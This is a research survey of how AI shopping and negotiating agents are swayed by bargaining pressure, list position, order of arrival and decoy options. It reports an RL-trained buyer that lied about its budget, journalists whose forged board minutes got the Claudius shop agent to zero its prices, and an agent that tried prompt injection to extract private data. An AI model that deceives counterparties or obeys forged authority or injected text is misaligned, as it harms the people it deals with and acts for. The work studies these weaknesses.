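Agents may struggle with hard bargainers partly because they lack practice. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted toward the behavior that earned the highest rewards. The buyer began as Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized 2025 model from Alibaba, and bargained with an untrained copy of itself over 802 products from a collection of Amazon price histories. Each training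 step used 512 negotiations of up to six rounds.

For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

When the budget exceeded the cost, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, so buying the camera at $50 would have earned 0.5. Ending without a deal earned 0, and bidding over the budget earned −1. For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so any deal had a negative reward and the best response was to walk away.

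In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open very low. Sellers then began to walk away, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point between steps 12 and 20. By step 30, the buyer had raised its opening offers a little and was closing more deals. In the last 30 steps, it lowered them again but kept closing about 90% of the possible deals, in longer conversations.

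The researchers illustrate the change with a cologne that cost the seller $23.24 and a buyer with a budget of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and, when the seller asked for $60, went straight to $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and lied that it could go no higher, though it had another $26 to spend. It got the cologne for $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus. The reward counted only money and the rules of the game, so training gave the buyer no reason to be honest.

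Liu and colleagues then tested several buyers on 128 other products. They instructed the seller, still an untrained Qwen3-30B, to beg desperately, insult and threaten the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. These are the average rewards.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
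| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |

The trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that predates the GPT-6 series, mostly reflects better bargaining, although Liu and colleagues present the buyer's results as robustness against manipulation. The lead was already 0.364 against ordinary sellers, who applied no pressure. It was 0.315 against begging sellers, 0.373 against insulting ones and only 0.118 against unyielding ones. If the buyer had learned to resist pressure, its lead should have grown when sellers applied it.

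The trained buyer seems more resistant when losses are measured proportionally. Against insulting sellers, it kept 65% of its usual reward, while GPT-5.4 kept only 31%. In absolute terms, however, the first four buyers in the table all lost between 0.25 and 0.28, although they differ greatly in skill. We would expect such similar losses if the insulting seller simply held out for higher prices with every buyer. The unyielding seller had explicit instructions to hold out.

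Begging had much less effect. GPT-5.4's loss of 0.022 is within the margin of error, and Kimi and DeepSeek lost about 0.05 and 0.04. GPT-4 was apparently more susceptible in 2024, though in a different game and against a different model. The trained buyer's reported reward of 0.695 may be too high. It closed only 77% of the possible deals with begging sellers, down from 92% with ordinary ones, and its reported share of the surplus in completed deals was 70%. Since a failed negotiation earns nothing, the 77% and 70% figures imply a reward of about 0.54, unless the researchers calculated one of them differently. At 0.54, the trained buyer would still beat GPT-5.4, but it would have lost far more to begging than GPT-5.4 did.

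The training also helped against a stronger opponent. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. But the trained buyer reached a deal in only 75% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4, which matters to a user who would rather pay a little more than go without.

### Shopkeepers and traders with real goods

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes, used those to get other quoted prices reduced, and received some items free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

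One employee asked why the shop gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Limited memory may also have contributed, because the shop's full history didn't fit in the model's context and Claudius had to rely on notes. Customers' pleading didn't cause all of the losses. The steepest one came from metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it paid because it hadn't looked up their cost.

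Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could also collect payment before ordering an item. A second Claude agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

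After Seymour arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up an item's full price rather than part of it. Seymour rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic gives more credit to the compulsory checks than to Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, so the drop in discounts doesn't by itself show that Claudius had become harder to persuade.

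Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both setups. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 of them took part and twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero. They first appealed to its "communist roots" and later used forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority. Claudius also ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which it gave away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

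The forged minutes worked, although appeals to authority had failed in Liu's benchmark. In those appeals, the counterparty invented a rule that limited its own offers, whereas the minutes purported to change who could give Claudius orders. In that respect, the minutes resemble prompt injection, the most damaging tactic in the benchmark, more than ordinary sales pressure.

These customers were people, many of them trying to break the system. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents instead bargained with one another over employees' belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and an agent, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had asked their agents to be friendly, and others had asked them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices the employees had set. After allowing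 for those, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. The employees chose their own instructions, and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

One employee told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In character, it begged for a bike, wiped away a tear and offered $55 for one priced at $75. The seller's agent proposed $65, halfway between the two, and the buyer's agent accepted. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In another run of the market, an agent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike to the same employee for $38. Across the whole market, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12.

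Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had agents trade books for employees in six offices. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model mattered more than the instructions. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

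That generosity was harmless among colleagues, but other agents may be less scrupulous. 凤凰网 also describes more than 180,000 negotiations between agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School. In one, an agent tried to use prompt injection to make its opponent reveal private information. According to people familiar with its work, Anthropic is now considering how wary an agent should be of its counterpart and how often it should check with its user before continuing.

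## Place in a list and order of arrival

A marketplace can influence an agent without any conversation, by arranging the offers. In a position effect, the agent sees several offers together, and an offer's place among them changes how often the agent picks it. In a first-proposal effect, offers arrive one after another, and the agent accepts the first without waiting for the rest. It may therefore never see a cheaper offer that would have arrived later, whereas an agent reading a list has every price in front of it.

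### A shop that shuffles its shelves

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and an instruction to choose a good product for a typical person, and it puts one product in the cart. It can't open product pages, so it has to decide from the titles, prices, ratings, review counts and badges shown there. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines.

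The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, each time shuffling the eight products, multiplying every price by a random factor (usually between about 0.55 and 1.8), and varying the ratings, review counts and badges. Shuffling meant that products in the top row were no better on average than those in the bottom row, so any extra sales there came from their position. Three models from 2025 each made nearly 4,000 choices.

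To separate the influence of position from that of price and everything else, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives each product a score, which is the sum of contributions from its row, column, price, rating, reviews and badges, plus a constant for that product's general appeal. The probability that the agent chooses product *j* is then

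exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

Fitting the model means finding the contributions, called coefficients, that best reproduce the agent's choices. Adding *c* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^*c*. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224, which multiplies the odds by 3.4. If Claude would choose a product 10% of the time in the bottom row, it would choose it 27% of the time in the top row.

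| Contribution to the score | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column (against fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column (against fourth) | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column (against fourth) | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Natural logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |

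If the eight products differed only in position, an agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply quite different shares.

| Model | Most popular place | Least popular place | Top row in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | 74% |
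| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% | 59% |

All three models favored the top row, but each favored a different column. GPT-4.1 chose the top left corner far more often than any other position, while Claude chose it slightly less often than if its choices had been spread evenly across the page. The best position for a seller therefore depends on which model the buyer uses.

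### The price of the top row

The same coefficients give position a value in money. Suppose a seller moves from the bottom row to the top and multiplies the price by λ. For Claude, the move adds 1.224 to the score and the higher price subtracts 1.623 × ln λ. The two cancel out when

λ = exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13

so the seller could charge about 113% more and sell as often as before. For GPT-4.1 the figure is 91%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 17%.

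A small difference in rating can cancel the position effect, even when that effect is equivalent to a doubling of price. Dividing 1.224 by Claude's 4.913 per star shows that a competitor in the bottom row makes up for its position with a rating 0.25 stars higher. The difference needed is 0.13 stars for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini. The price equivalents are large partly because these agents gave a lot of weight to ratings and rather little to price when their instructions didn't mention price. The 113% figure is also at the far end of the data, since fewer than 1% of the random price factors were that high.

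Another experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows more directly that agents don't simply pay double for a product in the top row. They filled the page with eight identical products and made one of them 10% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the cheaper one every time, compared with about 14% of the time if the coefficients above had applied here. It missed a 1% discount in 0.5% of trials. GPT-4.1 missed the 10% discount in 1.2% of trials and the 1% discount in 9.3%.

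Position therefore seems to matter most when the agent can't easily tell which product is better. If one stapler has more reviews, another is cheaper, and a third has a higher rating, several choices are defensible and the layout can determine which one the agent picks. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of the monetary value of sales wording, fits this account. Agents chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the wording gave them little reason to prefer either one.

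It is hard to say what the user loses when layout affects an agent's choice. If an agent buys one stapler from one layout and a different stapler from another, at least one purchase was second best, unless the two staplers were equally good. But ACES has no real user whose valuations could show which purchase was the mistake or how much the user lost. In an ordinary shop, preferring the top row could also be reasonable, because shops often put popular or relevant products there, unless the shop sells those positions.

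### A model update and newer models

A seller who does learn which position an agent favors can't rely on it for long. Allouah and colleagues first tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google replaced with the official release while they were writing. When they repeated part of the experiment on the new version, the slight preference for the bottom row had become a stronger preference for the top row. The top-row coefficient rose from −0.071 to 0.586, which raises the top row's share of choices among otherwise equal products from 48% to 64%.

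Sales changed with it, although the products were the same. The Fitbit Versa's share of the fitness-watch choices fell by about 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp and toilet paper became the best sellers. Even the official release's results varied over time. Its top-row coefficient in the main experiment rose from 0.344 in early August 2025 to 0.659 in late September, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same results on both dates.

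In a later poster for the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report testing the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They still found position effects that differ from model to model.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), the broadest check, had 28 models choose among real New York hotels, using short text descriptions with prices, ratings and amenities. It presented every set of hotels in two orders, so an agent that ignored order should pick the hotel listed earlier half the time. Five small models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, picked the earlier hotel 88% to 100% of the time. Whoever arranges the list for an agent built on one of these models largely determines which hotel it books, and could put the most expensive room first.

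The other 23 models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves, though some still favored one position. The Qwen3 models in this group picked the earlier hotel only about 20% of the time, while the larger Gemma 3 models picked it 56% to 66% of the time. Kireyev also gave a few models lists of five hotels, where a random choice would pick the first hotel 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five small models, chose the first hotel 61.2% of the time. Mistral-Nemo 12B, one of the 23, had picked the earlier hotel 81% of the time in the main test and chose the first of five 55.5% of the time. The other models given five hotels chose the first only 2% to 10% of the time.

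Kireyev's test was simpler than most real shopping, since the models answered with a single letter and never had to search or scroll. Still, it suggests that extreme position effects are mainly a problem in small models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which included a condition with the options in random order, humans preferred early positions far more strongly than most of the language models did, so human choices are not a safe standard of comparison.

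### The first proposal wins

Researchers tested both position and order of arrival in Microsoft's simulated market, where customers' agents search for businesses and exchange messages with them. To test position, they used three identical businesses and changed only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B preferred the business listed last, choosing it 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among home-improvement contractors.

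GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both showed clear position effects in ACES, where agents saw a picture of a page. In Microsoft's market, the agents read a short list of names and descriptions instead, and they could question each business before buying. A model's position effect in one kind of interface is evidently a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Microsoft's summary gives these shares for the models that completed purchases.

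| Model | First proposal chosen | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Across all the models and both types of business, the first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time. Microsoft's paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but that doesn't hold for every model. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, an advantage of 4.5 to 1. The larger ratios appear to come from very few purchases. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so Claude's 93.3% for the first proposal and 6.7% for the third probably represent 14 purchases and 1. If one more of the 15 had gone to the third proposal instead of the first, Claude's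 ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. The preference for the first proposal is too strong and widespread to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

The comparison with quality is a bigger problem because the businesses in the position test were identical, and the paper doesn't specify whether the competing proposals in the arrival test were too. If they were, an agent that took the first one lost nothing and saved its user some time, as with the two shops that both sold the camera for $50. The experiment shows that order of arrival influenced the agents, but not that they would pass up a better offer by accepting the first.

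When offers differ, the cost of not waiting is easy to estimate. Suppose three sellers offer the same camera, worth $60 to the buyer, at prices drawn independently and evenly from the range between $45 and $60. The first offer to arrive will cost $52.50 on average. The lowest of *n* such offers costs, on average,

45 + 15 / (*n* + 1)

which is $48.75 for three offers. An agent that always takes the first therefore gives up $3.75 of the $11.25 its user could have gained. It would lose much more if sellers knew of the habit, because the fastest one could then ask for nearly the full $60.

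Some evidence suggests that Microsoft's agents could compare offers. In one condition, the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, and compared the results with a benchmark that picked at random among businesses meeting every requirement. An agent that bought from the first suitable business to reply should do about as well as this benchmark, unless faster businesses also tended to be cheaper. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the benchmark and came close to the best possible result, so they probably gave some weight to price.

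It is also unclear how often the agents stopped early. Microsoft interprets the rates of 100% to mean that agents never waited for an alternative, but an agent in this market sees its messages only when it fetches them. If three proposals are already waiting, they enter the model's context together, and choosing the first is a position effect in a list of messages. An agent has failed to wait only if it pays before the other proposals arrive, and making agents wait would help only in that case.

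### More search results, worse purchases

The clearest losses in Microsoft's market came when the limit on search results rose from 3 to 100 and consumer welfare fell, as described earlier. Microsoft's paper reports a 44% decline for GPT-5, which implies a fall from about 2,000 points to about 1,100. This matches the chart in Microsoft's summary, but the summary's text gives 1,400, which is probably too high. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its normal settings.

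These losses are real within the simulation because the businesses differed, and a single missing item or amenity made a purchase worthless to the customer, who still paid for it. The researchers valued a suitable purchase at twice the average price of its items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $20 gains $20 if the meal is suitable and loses $20 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they asked for.

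Microsoft suspects that the habit of accepting early proposals contributes to the decline. With a hundred results, an agent is more likely to write to businesses that don't suit its customer. These businesses fill its context with replies, and one of them may well send the first proposal. If the agent accepts it, the customer pays for the wrong thing. In this account, the first-proposal effect does more harm when fewer of the businesses are suitable.

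The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and other findings suggest it is only a partial explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to far more businesses as the list grew, sending over 110 messages per customer instead of about 5, but customer welfare still fell from 1,700 to about 1,350. GPT-4.1 still sent only 5 to 10 messages, and customer welfare fell less, from 1,850 to 1,700. Contacting more businesses evidently didn't protect the customer, perhaps because the extra replies made the good offers harder to find.

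### Selling rank and speed

If agents favor certain places on a page, the platform can sell those places. Most shopping sites already sell prominent positions as advertising and mark them "Sponsored". In ACES, that label lowered a product's score by 0.135 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.248 for GPT-4.1 and 0.263 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving from the bottom row to the top raised the score by more than the label lowered it for all three models, though only barely for Gemini. A seller who paid for the move would therefore gain customers despite the label. Where agents accept the first proposal, sellers can gain a similar advantage by replying faster.

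Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, modeled a market in which a platform and six sellers learn by trial and error what earns them the most. The collusion is "vertical" because the businesses are at different levels of the market, and "tacit" because they never make an agreement. In each of 20,000 rounds, the platform decides how much weight to give quality and sellers' bids when ranking products, and it can also award badges. The sellers decide how much to bid and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the buyer's agent. Because both sides learn from their earnings, neither needs to know anything about the agent's biases.

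Affonso measured the consumer's surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Average consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the platform ranks by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Tailored descriptions helped consumers as long as the platform ranked products by quality. Better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more tailoring, which drew the agent toward better products. When bids decided the ranking instead, sellers of poor products could pay for the top positions. Position caused most of the harm, as surplus still fell by 29.4% with every other bias switched off.

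A formula, not a language model, made all of these purchases. It adds 0.15 × quality, subtracts 0.30 × price, and then adds bonuses for position, badges and sales tactics. A place in the top three adds 0.90, a figure Affonso based on ACES, and first place adds another 0.40, based on research into how models find facts in long texts. The 1.20 for a badge comes from studies of human shoppers. Affonso assumed the weights on quality and price. The sellers' costs are also assumed, but Affonso chose them to give profit margins like those in consumer electronics.

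Those two weights largely determine the result. On quality and price together, the best seller scores only about 0.05 higher than the worst, while first place adds 1.30. Without any biases, this buyer would choose almost at random and, by the formula, get an average surplus of about 0.14, which is less than the 0.191 it gets when the platform and the sellers both exploit it. The buyer does well in the fair market only because an honest ranking and badge lead it to the best product. The 37% loss therefore comes from misdirecting an agent that can hardly judge products for itself. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the platform and sellers together still did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but the excess fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

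The agents in ACES judged products much better than this formula implies. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra quarter of a star offset the advantage of the top row, whereas no difference in quality between Affonso's sellers can outweigh the advantage of first place. The platform in the model earns money only from bids and never loses a customer by recommending bad products, so it has no reason to rank products honestly. A real shop that sent agents to its worst products would risk returns, complaints and users who tell their agents to shop elsewhere.

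## Decoys and other added options

A counterparty can also change an agent's choice by adding an option that hardly anyone should want. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this effect in people in 1982. The added option, called a decoy, is worse than one existing option in every respect but worse than the other in only some respects. Three cameras that differ in price and in a score for picture quality can serve as an example.

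| Camera | Price | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 60 |
| B | $75 | 80 |
| C (the decoy) | $85 | 75 |

A buyer who cares only about price and quality has no reason to choose C, because B is cheaper and takes better pictures. A doesn't beat C outright, because C takes better pictures than A. Without C, the buyer has to decide whether B's extra 20 points of quality are worth another $25. Adding C gives buyers an option that B clearly beats, and they tend to choose B more often. Researchers call B the target and A the competitor.

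The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considers decoys almost always harmful to consumers, according to Which?, a British consumer organization that has tested decoy broadband packages on people.

### Regularity and irrelevant alternatives

Adding a decoy tests whether an agent's choices meet two conditions for consistency. Regularity means that adding an option C never makes the agent more likely to choose an existing option, A or B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding C doesn't change the odds between A and B, P(A)/P(B).

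Suppose an agent choosing between two cameras, A and B, picks each equally often. Adding a third camera could change its choices in several ways.

| Effect of the third camera | A | B | C | Odds of A against B | Regularity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (two cameras) | 50% | 50% | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| Takes equally from A and B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.0 | holds | holds |
| Takes mostly from B | 48% | 32% | 20% | 1.5 | holds | fails |
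| Makes B more attractive | 38% | 60% | 2% | 0.63 | fails | fails |

Adding a camera that takes its share mostly from B breaks independence but not regularity, since neither A nor B gains share. Any change that breaks regularity also breaks independence, because if B's share rises, the combined share of the other original options must fall, which changes B's odds against at least one of them.

Independence can fail even when an agent makes no mistake. Suppose an agent buys cameras A and B equally often, and then a second shop lists B at the same price. The agent might sensibly keep buying A half the time and split its purchases of B between the two shops, which doubles the odds of A against the original listing of B. Failures of regularity are harder to excuse, because an agent that would have bought A can still buy it after the new option is added.

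The distinction also affects how researchers analyze shopping data. The conditional logit model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to agents' purchases assumes independence, meaning the odds of choosing one product over another depend only on those two products' scores. Such a model can't represent a decoy effect unless someone adds a term for it.

### Decoys in product questions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested language models using Huber, Payne and Puto's design. They wrote 432 questions with two options and 5,184 with an added decoy, covering frying pans, phones, cars and real estate. Each option had only a price and a quality rating. The decoy differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, was 10 to 20 points lower in quality, or both. They used every order of the options and measured how much more often a model chose the target when the decoy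 was present.

The researchers were mainly interested in instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, so they compared models with and without it. These are the changes in the target's share, in percentage points.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Target is the more expensive option | Target is the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −15 | −17 |
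| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | No | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | No | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Yes | +38 | +5 |

A positive number violates regularity, and GPT-4's 38 points is a very large violation. GPT-4 sometimes refused to choose, so its figures come from prompts that began with an unrelated sample question. Only instruction-tuned models have sizeable positive numbers, and none has one in both columns. A decoy that made GPT-4 choose expensive phones more often might therefore not have helped a seller of cheap ones.

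Some of the negative numbers mostly reflect the order of the options rather than the decoys. DaVinci nearly always chose the last option. Averaged over all orders, a model that does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. That is a drop of 17 points, about the same as DaVinci's.

Flan-T5's result was −18. It chose the more expensive of two products almost every time, so a decoy had little room to raise that product's share. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, Flan-T5 sometimes bought the decoy instead. A user would then pay more for something no better, and a seller who included the decoy only to sell the target would lose a sale of the target.

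### Two nurses and a weaker applicant

In those questions, the models had to decide for themselves how much a point of quality was worth. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 act as a recruiter for six jobs, and told them that the two qualifications for each job were equally important. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and a second had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, so it was worse than the first candidate on both qualifications but had more patient care experience than the second.

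Valkanova and Yordanov tested all six orders of the candidates, with 100 answers per order for GPT-4. The decoy raised the target's chance of getting the job for every occupation and both models, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. In that case, a decoy with the same degree as the target still produced the effect. GPT-4's shifts were larger on average than GPT-3.5's and varied more from job to job, though the sizes are plotted without exact numbers. Because they measure the rise in the target's probability, as Itzhak and colleagues do, every positive shift breaks regularity.

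With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the prompt used pronouns of the same gender for both, a detail that should have been irrelevant. A warning that explained the effect, with an example and advice on avoiding it, made no significant difference on average. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect in two occupations and slightly strengthened it in the others. Candidates worse than both of the others had little influence.

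An applicant could exploit this by sending in a second, weaker CV under another name. In the experiment, however, the employer loses nothing by hiring the target, because both nurses have nine years of experience, divided in opposite ways between two equally important skills. The rejected nurse has grounds to complain, but the decoy would harm the employer only if the employer had a reason to prefer that nurse.

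Similar effects appear in other tasks. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had people and language models rate the credibility of medical search results, and found that the decoy effect was more widespread in the models. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models and found both attraction (the usual decoy effect) and repulsion, in which the added option shifts choices toward the competitor. A seller who adds a decoy without knowing how the buyer's model will react could therefore help a rival.

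### An option worse than both

An added option can affect the choice between two others even if it favors neither. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a worse combination of return and risk than either original. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

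The researchers measured independence with an index,

2 / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the factor by which the odds between the first two portfolios change, counted upward in either direction. The index is 1 if the odds don't change, 0.67 if they double or halve, and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.503. Across the 12 models, the averages ran from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a change in the odds of about 17%, down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to a factor of 15.

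These changes in odds exaggerate the practical effect. If a model already picks one portfolio 98% of the time, a rise to 99.5% multiplies the odds by four but changes very few choices. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength varies, which matters only when the model is close to indifferent. Chance also lowers some of the scores. For most of the commercial models, the researchers had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers, and the index counts random error in either direction as a change. This error can't explain the result for Gemma 4, because they read its probabilities directly from the model.

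Adding an option that almost nobody picks can also break regularity. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" a probability of 75% when "not at all important" is left off the list, and 84% when it is included.

### Nearly 300,000 calls to Jev

The largest test of independence concerns text classification, where the options are labels and one of them is correct. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They preregistered their hypotheses, materials and analysis in October 2026 and made 299,463 calls to the model.

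The texts were mostly customers' requests, such as messages to a bank, which Jev had to sort by purpose. For each text, the researchers offered the correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated most plausible, then added a third label. They measured shifts on the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where Jev had given both original labels a probability of at least 5%. They ran each set of options more than once and subtracted the variation between identical calls.

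Every kind of added label changed the odds. On the customer requests, the systematic shift was typically 0.20 to 0.52 in the natural log of the odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability.

Adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability from the wrong label and shifted the odds toward the correct answer by about 10%, or nearly twice that when the added label came first in the list. This is the opposite of a decoy effect, which would have made the wrong label more popular. Adding a label similar to the correct answer raised the odds for some texts and lowered them for others, and these shifts roughly canceled out on average when the added label came last.

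Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, which is similar to listing the same camera in a second shop. The average probabilities were as follows.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Under strict independence, the correct label's share would have fallen to about 49%. Jev instead took most of the paraphrase's share from the wrong label, as a sensible chooser would, but gave the paraphrase only about half the share it gave the original wording. On these averages, Jev violated independence but not regularity, since neither original label gained share. The researchers leave a proper test of regularity for later work.

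The shifts grew as the list got longer. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2.8, and Jev's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding one label hardly affected accuracy, and unless the label was a paraphrase, it changed Jev's top choice in only 5% to 6% of the banking messages.

These results are compatible with those on nurses and phones. None of Jev's labels had a price or a quality score, so an added label could resemble another but couldn't be worse than it on every attribute, as a decoy must be. Jev is also a specialized classifier. When Rajput and colleagues gave the same lists to a small general model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, one added label typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three. The odds barely changed with a model that scored each label separately.

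### Decoys in a shop

The shopping experiments of 2025 and 2026 have largely left out decoys. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by co-author Kevin Bösch as showing that the decoy effect carries over to agents that operate a computer, but its own experiment covers preselected products and social influence. ABxLab, an earlier shopping test that *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes as its closest predecessor, varied prices, ratings, order and wording. In the mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues, a seller's agent could rewrite its product's description but couldn't add a product.

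*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what users lose. It tested agents in nine mock marketplaces where exactly one product was best for the user. The marketplaces could steer agents in eight ways, including sponsored placement and costs that appear late. Agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without any of the eight and 17.3% of the time with all of them. None of the eight is a decoy, and the catalog is the same in both conditions.

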